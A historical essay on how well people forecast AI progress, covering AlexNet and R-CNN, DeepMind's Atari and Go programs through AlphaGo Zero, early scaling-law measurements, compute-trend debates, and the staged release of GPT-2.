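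They posted the R-CNN paper in November 2013, thirteen months after the workshop. In the paper's final version, R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 PASCAL test. An earlier system that chose regions the same way but used hand-designed features had scored 35.1%. The comparison gives an unusually clear measure of how much difference the learned features made.

A vision researcher who wrote in October 2012 that AlexNet had not solved detection was right, because the method still needed work. Most entries in ImageNet's own detection contest in 2013 used convolutional networks, and their scores ranged from 1% to about 23%. R-CNN later scored 31.4% on the same test, so anyone who had concluded that such networks would never be much use for detection was proved wrong within about a year.

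Other researchers changed methods before anyone could explain why the networks worked. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that there was "no clear understanding" of AlexNet's performance. They then used pictures of what its layers responded to to build a better network. By May 2014 LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, was describing convolutional networks as the dominant method for many perception tasks (*Convolutional Networks*, 2014). Slides from ImageNet (2017) show that the contest's error rate eventually fell to about 3%.

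Doubts about machines' use of vision lasted longer. In Bohannon (2014), *Helping robots see the big picture*, the AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix recommended a video of a robot making a sandwich as an ironic summary of machine vision. The robot dropped a slice of bread, which bounced off the toaster. This was fair criticism of robots but weak evidence about how far image recognition would improve.

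### Karpathy's post of October 2012

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a blog post on 22 October 2012 called "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away". The Florence conference had opened about two weeks earlier, so the result had already been announced. He mentioned ImageNet only as an example of a narrow test and did not discuss AlexNet.

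Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, began with a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice the foot and know that pressing on a scale raises the reading. The viewer must also realise that the man cannot see Obama behind him, that people worry about their weight, and that the onlookers are laughing at the confusion to come. Karpathy listed these inferences and others. A program could name every object in the picture without understanding the scene, and he pointed out that the standard tests required none of these inferences.

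Karpathy was right about this, as contest scores improved for years without computers gaining that kind of understanding. He also foresaw that getting "the right training data in the right form" would be a central problem.

His reading of what it would take was less accurate. Karpathy considered the view that researchers needed only much more data from images, video and "maybe text", together with a good learning algorithm, and rejected it because too many pieces were missing. He thought computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that also accepted images and could explain many visual jokes. It had learned mostly from text and pictures and had no body. (Karpathy's own photograph is a poor test of such a model, because by then his explanation of the joke had been on the internet for a decade.)

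Karpathy predicted no date in the post, so it is hard to say whether ten and a half years counts as "really, really far away". He did not stay pessimistic for long. He went on to work on neural networks for images and joined OpenAI at its founding in 2015.

### Why Hinton and Sutskever expected it

Hinton had believed in neural networks since the 1970s, and in 1986 he helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard way of training them. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how a small change to each parameter would alter that error. The method disappointed its supporters for about twenty years, so Hinton's belief is weak evidence that he knew what would happen in 2012 in particular. The speech results of 2009 are better evidence, because they gave him a recent reason to think that graphics cards had changed the situation.

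The best statement with a known date is in the AlexNet paper of December 2012. The Toronto researchers wrote that results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and that they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip on a graphics card.) They wrote this after the contest but before most of the later progress, and they correctly named the main cause of that progress, though better designs also contributed a good deal. The paper also predicted that training on unlabelled data would help. Such training took longer to prove important, and did so first in language.

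Sutskever gave another reason, based on the speed of human perception, in an interview that O'Reilly, a technology publisher, released in August 2015. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and usually much less often, yet people recognise an object in a fraction of a second. The brain therefore has time for perhaps ten steps in sequence, although huge numbers of neurons can work at once in each step. He concluded that a large network with about ten layers should be able to do the same job.

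This argument suggests that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it. In 2010 James Martens, also at Toronto, had trained networks of roughly this depth from random parameters, which made it more plausible that training would succeed. In a May 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever recalled thinking that backpropagation would work and doubting only whether there was enough compute for a convincing result. Krizhevsky's very fast code for graphics cards removed that doubt. These recollections date from years after the success, and hindsight may have made them neater.

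According to a summary by Summify, a service that condenses recordings, Sutskever said in the same interview that large labelled datasets and graphics cards had not been enough, and that researchers also needed the conviction that combining them would work. This claim is well supported. ImageNet had been available since 2009, and Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics cards was older. Anyone could have entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, but the Toronto team was the first to do so. Li had been right about data, but she recalled that most people she knew regarded the neural network as a "dusty artifact".

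But conviction alone does not show that a researcher is right rather than stubborn. Many AI researchers were equally sure of methods that failed, and interviewers rarely ask them about it. Hinton was also confident in a forecast he made about radiologists in 2016, which turned out less well. The Toronto team stood out in 2012 because it had a specific reason to think an old obstacle had gone, and could test this in a week on two graphics cards.

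### The auction of Hinton's company

Companies acted faster than most academics. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, reports that Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu, wrote to Hinton within days of the paper appearing. Baidu soon offered $12 million for a few years of work by Hinton and his two students. Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers, and the three formed DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plans to make any.

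They auctioned it by email in December 2012 from Hinton's hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during a research conference. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, Legg's two-year-old company, all bid. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google because he thought the research would fare best there.

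Since Hinton ended the bidding early, nobody knows how high it would have gone. Two companies were willing to pay more than $40 million for three people, which is strong evidence that they took the result seriously but weak evidence of how likely they thought a major advance was. If Google expected success to be worth $1 billion, a 4.4% chance of it would have justified the price. Google's revenue that year was about $50 billion, so it could easily afford to be wrong. DeepMind's bid may be better evidence, because it was a small company offering its own equity.

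### Atari and the purchase of DeepMind

A year later DeepMind combined the convolutional network with the kind of learning that Tesauro had used in TD-Gammon. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (December 2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play seven video games from the 1970s and 1980s. A network received the last few screen images and the score, and nobody told it what the objects were or how to play. For each possible action, it estimated the total of future points, and it learned by a rule called Q-learning:

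new estimate for an action = old estimate + *a* × (points just won + *g* × best estimate on the next screen − old estimate)

Here *a* again sets the speed of learning, and *g* is a number slightly below one that makes later points count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the action wins 1 point, and the best estimate on the next screen is 6. With *g* at 0.99 and *a* at 0.1, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 5.94 − 5), or about 5.19. Because successive screens are nearly identical, the program stored its recent experience and learned from random samples of it, which made training more stable.

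| Game | Network's average score | Human player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The researchers called the human player an expert, but the player's scores came from about two hours of practice on each game. The networks did best in games that depended on quick reactions and badly in those that required planning further ahead. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each of the seven games. More importantly, the same design and settings worked for every game. Tesauro's critics had suspected that TD-Gammon succeeded because of something special about backgammon, and this result was good evidence that the approach could work beyond it.

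Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport it isn't* gives the price as £400 million, and slides from Sichuan University Library (2025) give $650 million for a company of 50 people, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. That is about $13 million per employee, compared with nearly $15 million for each of the three people at DNNresearch. Google paid roughly its earlier price for scarce researchers but hired many more of them, so the purchase was a less dramatic change of opinion than the total suggests.

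The buyers could judge the evidence better than most outsiders, though they had little technical information that wasn't public. The Toronto team had published its method and released its code, and DeepMind had posted the Atari paper a month before the sale. Yu had been on the team that won the first ImageNet contest in 2010, so he knew how hard it was to gain even two percentage points. He had also met Hinton at a workshop on deep learning. Google and Microsoft had seen neural networks improve their own speech recognisers. Google's engineers spent an evening with Hinton's students before bidding, and a company buying DeepMind could question its staff about unpublished work.

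Large companies also had more to gain than a professor did from even a modest improvement, because they owned enormous collections of photographs and recordings and could buy as many graphics cards as they liked. Once they had hired the researchers, they helped bring about the progress they had bet on by supplying the data and compute that, according to the AlexNet paper, would improve results.

Google also made bets that did not work out. In 2013 it bought several robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots, which it acquired in December, a month before it bought DeepMind. It agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017, before the company had put a robot on general sale.

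## Computer Go before and after AlphaGo, 2014–2017

In 1997, several commentators on Deep Blue correctly predicted that its methods would fail at Go. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the best Go programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional. Just over two years later, a DeepMind program beat one of the strongest players in the world.

### Why the methods that won at chess failed at Go

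Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). After four moves, there are 1.5 million possible positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even after discarding most of the possibilities.

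A fast program still has to judge the positions it reaches. In chess, it can do this roughly by adding up the values of the pieces, with 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. Go stones are all alike, and what matters is whether the opponent can eventually capture them, which may depend on a single stone. Expert players could often see at a glance whether stones would be captured, but they could not write down how they knew. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

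From about 2005, programmers got around the second problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains. To judge a position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, notes who won, and starts again. If it wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and 54% of those that follow move B, A is probably better. The program spends most of its time on moves that have done well, but keeps sampling the others. This took Go programs to strong amateur level within a few years, after which progress slowed.

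### Forecasts from 1997 to 2014

The best-known forecast about computer Go came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, who said in a 1997 article that a computer might need a hundred years, "maybe even longer", to beat people at it. Hut thought so because a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That fairly described the programs of 1997, but it didn't indicate how fast they would improve.

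Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, correctly predicted when a champion-level Go program would arrive but was wrong about how it would work. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that brute-force search, which Go programmers dismissed, could produce one within ten years. He argued that known methods of discarding bad moves would keep the search about as small as in chess, but that judging each final position might take up to a million times as much work. He expected faster hardware to supply that factor of a million. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, using 480 of them together would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten more years of progress would multiply it by 100 again. The champion-level program arrived in under nine years, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

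In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College extrapolated from a single program, MoGo, which had beaten a professional in August 2008 with a nine-stone head start. With twice the computing power, MoGo won 63% of games against its former self, an improvement worth about half a stone. Each additional stone therefore required four times the computing power, or about four years of progress in chips. MoGo had eight stones to make up, so Hearn estimated 32 years. He admitted that this ignored better algorithms, which he thought might save a decade, and said that ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable", a guess that proved much closer.

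Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made a better forecast in 2011 by extrapolating the programs' actual playing strength, which reflected new ideas as well as faster chips. His extrapolation put superhuman play in 2015, one year too early. Matches played by John Tromp, a good amateur, also showed how fast programs were improving. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp won a $1,000 bet against the programs by beating one 4–0 in 2010, then lost 3–1 to another in January 2012.

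In early 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start. A reporter for Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought that might be too optimistic. After AlphaGo, journalists often repeated Coulom's guess as expert opinion in general, though nobody had surveyed the experts.

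A reader, Alex Lamb, commented on *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprinted the exchange, to ask whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Both were main components of AlphaGo, but Lamb added that the approach would not match the best programs. Schaeffer and colleagues, who knew the field far better, expected programs to reach the top eventually by adding "a dash of knowledge" to random play, and did not discuss neural networks.

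### Two papers in December 2014

Seven months after Coulom's remark, two groups showed that a neural network could play decent Go without looking ahead. Both used convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest, and treated the board as a picture.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014), at the University of Edinburgh, trained an eight-layer network to predict experts' next moves, using nearly 15 million positions from their games. Training took four days on one graphics card. The network predicted the correct move 41% of the time on professional games and 44% on games from an online server, a few points better than earlier programs. Clark and Storkey then had it play whole games, using its top prediction as each move. It won nearly 90% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which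 used Monte Carlo search. They estimated its level at 4 to 5 kyu, a middling amateur rank that usually takes a person years to reach.

Later that month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported stronger results from Google and DeepMind. Their best network had 12 layers and predicted 55% of expert moves. Aja Huang, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions. The network played about as well as Pachi, a leading search program, when Pachi was limited to 10,000 random games per move, but won only 11% of their matches when Pachi's limit was 100,000.

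They also varied the size of the network:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The accuracy figures in the two papers are not comparable, because only Maddison and colleagues told their networks which stones were the most recent. This helps a network predict an expert's next move, which is often a reply nearby. Clark and Storkey left the information out because they thought it would make the network play worse. Their Edinburgh network predicted only 44% of moves but beat GNU Go far more often than Maddison and colleagues' three-layer network, which predicted 48%.

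In the second paper, however, larger networks clearly played better, and the researchers saw signs that there was more to gain. The network tended to misjudge large groups of stones, which Monte Carlo search handles well, and a program combining the two beat the network alone in 87% of games. The researchers concluded that they had "two core elements that scale effectively with increased computational resource", and expected considerably stronger programs as chips improved. Clark and Storkey likewise wrote that larger networks would probably help and that adding search was the obvious next step.

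Erik Bernhardsson, a software engineer who had been training networks to play chess, was one of a few outsiders who saw this immediately. In *Deep learning for… Go* (11 December 2014), he discussed the Edinburgh paper and proposed training the network to evaluate positions as well as predict moves, then adding a deep search. He was willing to bet "a couple of hundred bucks" that this would produce the best Go engine in the world. His proposal almost describes AlphaGo, which played its first match against a professional ten months later. Bernhardsson gave no date and did not say the engine would beat the best human players, but his prediction was public and specific, and he identified the right cause.

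The MIT Technology Review went further on 15 December and announced that one of the last bastions of human mastery was "about to fall". It conceded that Clark and Storkey had not suggested this, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014). The economist Arnold Kling wrote in *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go* that if the magazine was right, the world of Go was "about to be completely upended". The magazine was right, but it based its prediction on a network that lost most of its games to Fuego, and magazines often predict such turning points. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, was a more careful judge, and he predicted at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

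Others were already building such programs. Two of the four researchers behind the Google paper, Huang and David Silver, worked at DeepMind and went on to lead the AlphaGo project. At Facebook, Tian and Zhu built on both papers in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), which combined a network with search. By January 2016 their program was ranked 5 dan on an online server, level with the best programs except AlphaGo.

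### The match against Fan Hui

On 27 January 2016, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in a post called *AlphaGo* that their program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap.

AlphaGo used two kinds of network to guide a Monte Carlo search. A policy network learned to predict expert moves, as in the 2014 papers, and DeepMind then improved a copy of it by letting it play against itself. A value network learned from self-played games to estimate the chance of winning from a position, which programmers had been unable to write rules for. During a game, AlphaGo explored the move with the highest value of

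average result so far + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, *N* is how often the search has already tried it, and *c* sets how much weight to give the network's opinion. Suppose the network gives one move 40% and another 4%. The first begins with ten times the bonus, but after nine visits its bonus has shrunk to 0.40/10, the same as the other's 0.04/1. The search therefore starts with moves that look natural to an expert and turns to stranger ones if the natural ones disappoint. AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end.

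Most of the AI researchers journalists consulted were impressed, and several had a good sense of what would come next. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), Bart Selman said that superhuman play now seemed "quite likely" to be within reach. Stuart Russell noted that the world's best player was considerably stronger than Fan, but said he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer, because Fan had not won a game. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had not expected this result so soon.

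### Predictions for the match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's next match was five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, who had dominated professional Go for much of the previous decade. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built the program that solved checkers and co-written *Go-bot, Go*, expected Lee to win. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he pointed out that Deep Blue's line of machines had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion. He thought AlphaGo might need "a year or two" because, like a child prodigy, it lacked experience. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, who had heard more about the program, gave each side a 50% chance of winning.

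The professionals were more confident. Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Lynn, a scholar of Korea who wrote about the match during play. Lee at first expected to win 5–0, but lowered this to 4–1 after learning how AlphaGo's algorithms worked (Conn, 2016, *The Human Dethroning Continues*). AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

Lee and Ke Jie had studied the games against Fan and correctly judged that AlphaGo was weaker than they were. DeepMind later estimated the October version's rating at 3,144 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Lee's rating was around 3,500, so that version would have won perhaps one game in nine against him. But DeepMind kept training AlphaGo for another five months and estimated the rating of the version that played Lee at 3,739, high enough to win about 97% of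 its games against the October version. A human champion hardly changes in five months, and Schaeffer's eight-year figure for chess was based on machines that engineers had improved largely by hand.

The October games were also a poor measure of AlphaGo's strength at the time. A player who wins 87% of games against an opponent has an even chance of winning five in a row, so a player only somewhat stronger than Fan could have beaten him 5–0, as could a far stronger one. AlphaGo also chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it could play quietly once it was ahead. The referee of the October match noticed that it played calmly. Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the Seoul games, found it much more aggressive there, but could not tell whether it had improved or was responding to a stronger opponent.

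After AlphaGo won the first two games against Lee, Ke Jie gave himself a 60% to 70% chance of beating it. He played it in May 2017 and lost all three games. DeepMind rated the version he faced more than 1,000 points above the one that played in Seoul, so his estimate, like Lee's, was out of date.

### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Some people took AlphaGo as evidence that AI could improve in sudden jumps, because it had come a decade earlier than expected. Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student who studied AI policy, questioned this in an analysis written between the two matches. He argued that people should account for the hardware, data and people that went into the program before drawing that conclusion.

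The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics cards, more than anyone had reported using for Go before. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,200 with little hardware and well over 3,000 with the most. The stronger version would beat the weaker one in at least 99 games out of 100, although both used the same algorithm. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas Facebook had one or two. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore didn't separate the effect of a better method from that of far more hardware and staff, and Brundage thought nobody could yet say how large the improvement was on equal hardware.

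Brundage also doubted that the result came a decade early, pointing out that Coulom's guess was one man's opinion, that Yamashita's extrapolation had been close, and that Bowling had estimated five years at most. He concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend for small teams, and that people should have expected some jump once a rich company made a serious effort. He recalled saying on Twitter before the match that Coulom was too pessimistic.

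Brundage's reading was careful and did not belittle the result. He thought the result showed that learning from reward kept improving with more hardware and data, and that human ability was not a natural stopping point. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs had taken more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to beating everyone. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, with faster chips, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

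### What the victory implied for other problems

The case for calling AlphaGo a narrow achievement rested on three features of Go: its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner. A program can therefore easily practise against itself millions of times, which it cannot do in medicine or law. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the victory "relatively narrow" in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016). Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* stated that the algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs".

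The lack of novelty could also be a reason to expect more, because if familiar methods could beat Lee when combined well and given enough computing, they might do the same elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the technology as "very much continuous" with several years of earlier work, in a Wired article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016). In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016), Nielsen expected AlphaGo to have far-reaching consequences, unlike Deep Blue, because its networks had learned something like human intuition. Rossi and Selman also thought that combining learning with search would work outside games.

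In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. People had discussed the idea during the Seoul match. Someone in the forum thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* joked that rediscovering 2,500 years of human knowledge would take the program quite a while, "like a few months or so", but it took less than three days.

AlphaGo Zero had one network with two outputs: a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who would win. It began with random parameters. For each move in a game against itself, it ran a search guided by the network, and the search usually settled on better moves than the network had first proposed. DeepMind then trained the network to reduce

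(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where *z* is the final result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π is the share of its effort that the search gave to each move. If the network had given a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its effort there, training pushed the 10% towards 60%. The better network then made the next search stronger. After 36 hours this program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0.

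Brundage had said that he would be more impressed if AlphaGo could learn from self-play alone, and AlphaGo Zero did. Its hardware also provided part of the answer to his question about computing power. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Much of the improvement since Seoul therefore came from better methods. However, DeepMind had moved much of the computation from playing to training, which was still computationally intensive, with 4.9 million games in those three days.

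AlphaGo Zero played only Go. According to Wikipedia, its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi through self-play, and the later MuZero learned without being given the rules. These programs showed that the method was not specific to Go, but Littman's objection still applied because board games offered exact results and unlimited practice.

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written for the tenth anniversary of the match, listed the systems Hassabis regarded as AlphaGo's descendants. He had led the project, so he had a strong incentive to include many. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. It learned mainly from shapes that scientists had already measured, so it owed little to self-play or search. AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaGo because it uses AlphaZero's learning and search to write mathematical proofs. It was part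 of the first AI effort to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs and has found a new way to multiply matrices.

In both mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, much as the rules of Go allow or forbid a move, and a computer can measure whether a program runs faster. Nielsen, Rossi and Selman were therefore right that learning plus search would spread. The sceptics were right that the method depended on answers a computer could check, but wrong to assume that few important problems met this condition.

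Neither side foresaw which method would produce a general system first. Brundage wrote in 2016 that researchers were finding general methods for building narrow systems, and that general systems had not yet had their "AlphaGo moment". He wondered whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant highly competent with language, and found the question hard to answer. Developers later built such assistants by first training them to predict text written by people, as DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict people's moves.

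## GPT-2 and the first measurements of scaling, 2017–early 2020

The work that led to language assistants attracted less attention than DeepMind's work on Go. In late 2017, soon after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, researchers at Baidu reported how much a neural network's errors fall as it trains on more examples. The next year, OpenAI started building larger and larger language models, and by January 2020 its researchers had a formula for how much each increase in size would help. All of this was public, but few people thought it was important.

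### Baidu's learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on increasingly large parts of each dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time, until the largest part was at least a hundred times the size of the smallest. At each step they tried networks of many sizes and kept the one that did best on unseen examples, so that a network too small for its data would not distort the result. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-card time.

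Once a network had enough data to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law:

error = *k* / *m*ᵇ

Here *m* is the amount of training data, *k* depends on the task and the network, and *b* sets how quickly the error falls. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.

| Task | *b* | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
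| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

A better network design lowered *k* but left *b* almost unchanged. Researchers might therefore gain no more from a year spent on a new design than from collecting more data.

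In these figures, language improved most slowly with data, and Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve much. Someone deciding where to spend money on this evidence would have picked images or speech. But those tasks needed examples that people had labelled, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. The web held trillions of words, so language was where a company could most easily get thousands of times more data.

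Nobody could explain the curves either. Existing theory predicted an exponent *b* of 0.5 or 1, far above the measured values, and a trend that nobody understands may stop at any point. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues presented the first theory that predicts such exponents for modern language models in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They derive the exponents from how quickly the statistical link between two words in the text weakens with distance, and how much each extra word of context helps in guessing the next. The theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance.

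The Baidu researchers were right about the curves but drew mainly practical conclusions from them. They concluded that an engineer could test designs on small datasets, spot a faulty training run by its distance from the curve, or work out how much hardware a target would require. They did not suggest that a language model's loss might fall far enough for it to answer questions or write programs.

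### What Amodei and Sutskever believed

Dario Amodei had seen a similar curve at Baidu, where he was first author of a 2016 paper on the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. Hestness and colleagues noted that its errors also fell as a power law with more data. By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever led research.

Amodei has said in later interviews that he wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his account, it argued that results depended mainly on compute, data and a few other basic ingredients, and much less on clever techniques. If so, he held this view by 2017, but his earliest clear public statement of it came in May 2018, in an analysis of computing trends written with Danny Hernandez. For Sutskever, the best early evidence is still the 2012 AlexNet paper, which predicted gains from faster chips and bigger datasets.

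### "AI and Compute" and the limit on spending

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated how much compute had gone into well-known AI results since 2012. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet had used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero about 1,900. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in under six years, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez warned that past trends could not show how long this growth would last, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident" that it would soon stop.

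One writer, in the forum post *On AI and Compute*, at first took the trend as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. Others calculated how much it would cost to continue the trend.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The compute in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed no company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 tenfold increases. At that rate, companies would reach this limit in about 3.7 to 4.6 years, between early 2022 and early 2023. Even with government money and much cheaper chips, the trend could last ten years at most.

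Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, an essay revised on 9 February 2019. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth was also harder to sustain. He therefore thought people should expect progress to slow "pretty soon", barring major changes, though he allowed that there might be good reasons to expect otherwise.

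Carey was right that the trend, a doubling of the largest training run's compute every 3.4 months, could not last, and it ended almost at once. GPT-3, the largest language model of May 2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes is only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Had the trend held, the largest run would have grown more than 500-fold between the two. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was wrong when he told a committee of Congress that he expected the trend to continue for five years.

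But progress did not slow when the trend did. A later analysis of many more systems found that compute had doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2022, so the limit on spending was much further away. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. By Carey's calculation, companies following the trend would have been spending $20 billion by then.

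Garfinkel also assumed that progress would roughly follow the compute used by the largest project. But AlphaGo Zero had used its compute to learn one board game, and when OpenAI used about twice as much to train a model on text, the model could translate, write essays and answer questions. Carey's comparison with the brain should have made people cautious about judging progress by total compute. By Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, AlphaGo Zero had already used more compute than a person's brain does in 18 years.

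### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI released its first such model, now called GPT-1, in June 2018. It was a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced a year earlier. When a transformer predicts the next word, it can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage, and during training it can process all of a passage's words at once, which suits graphics cards. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and was trained to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task, and it beat the previous best systems on 9 of 12 tests. The first stage, on the books, was the kind of training on unlabelled data that AlexNet's developers had expected to help.

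GPT-2 had nearly the same design, with 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. This time OpenAI did not train the model separately for each task. To get a summary, for example, the researchers gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online write before a summary, and let it continue the text.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who included Amodei and Sutskever, found that GPT-2 matched three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples at answering questions about a passage. It could also translate a little French, although the researchers had tried to keep other languages out of its training data. They trained four sizes of model, and scores on many tasks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the size was multiplied. Even the largest model had not learned everything it could from its data, so readers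 of the paper could infer that a bigger one would probably do better.

### The dispute over GPT-2's release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version. OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* cited "concerns about malicious applications", including fake news, impersonation and spam, and called the limited release an experiment in responsible disclosure.

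Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 model for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of creating hype and fear while making it hard for others to reproduce the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two Brown University students built their own copy of the full model for about $50,000. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

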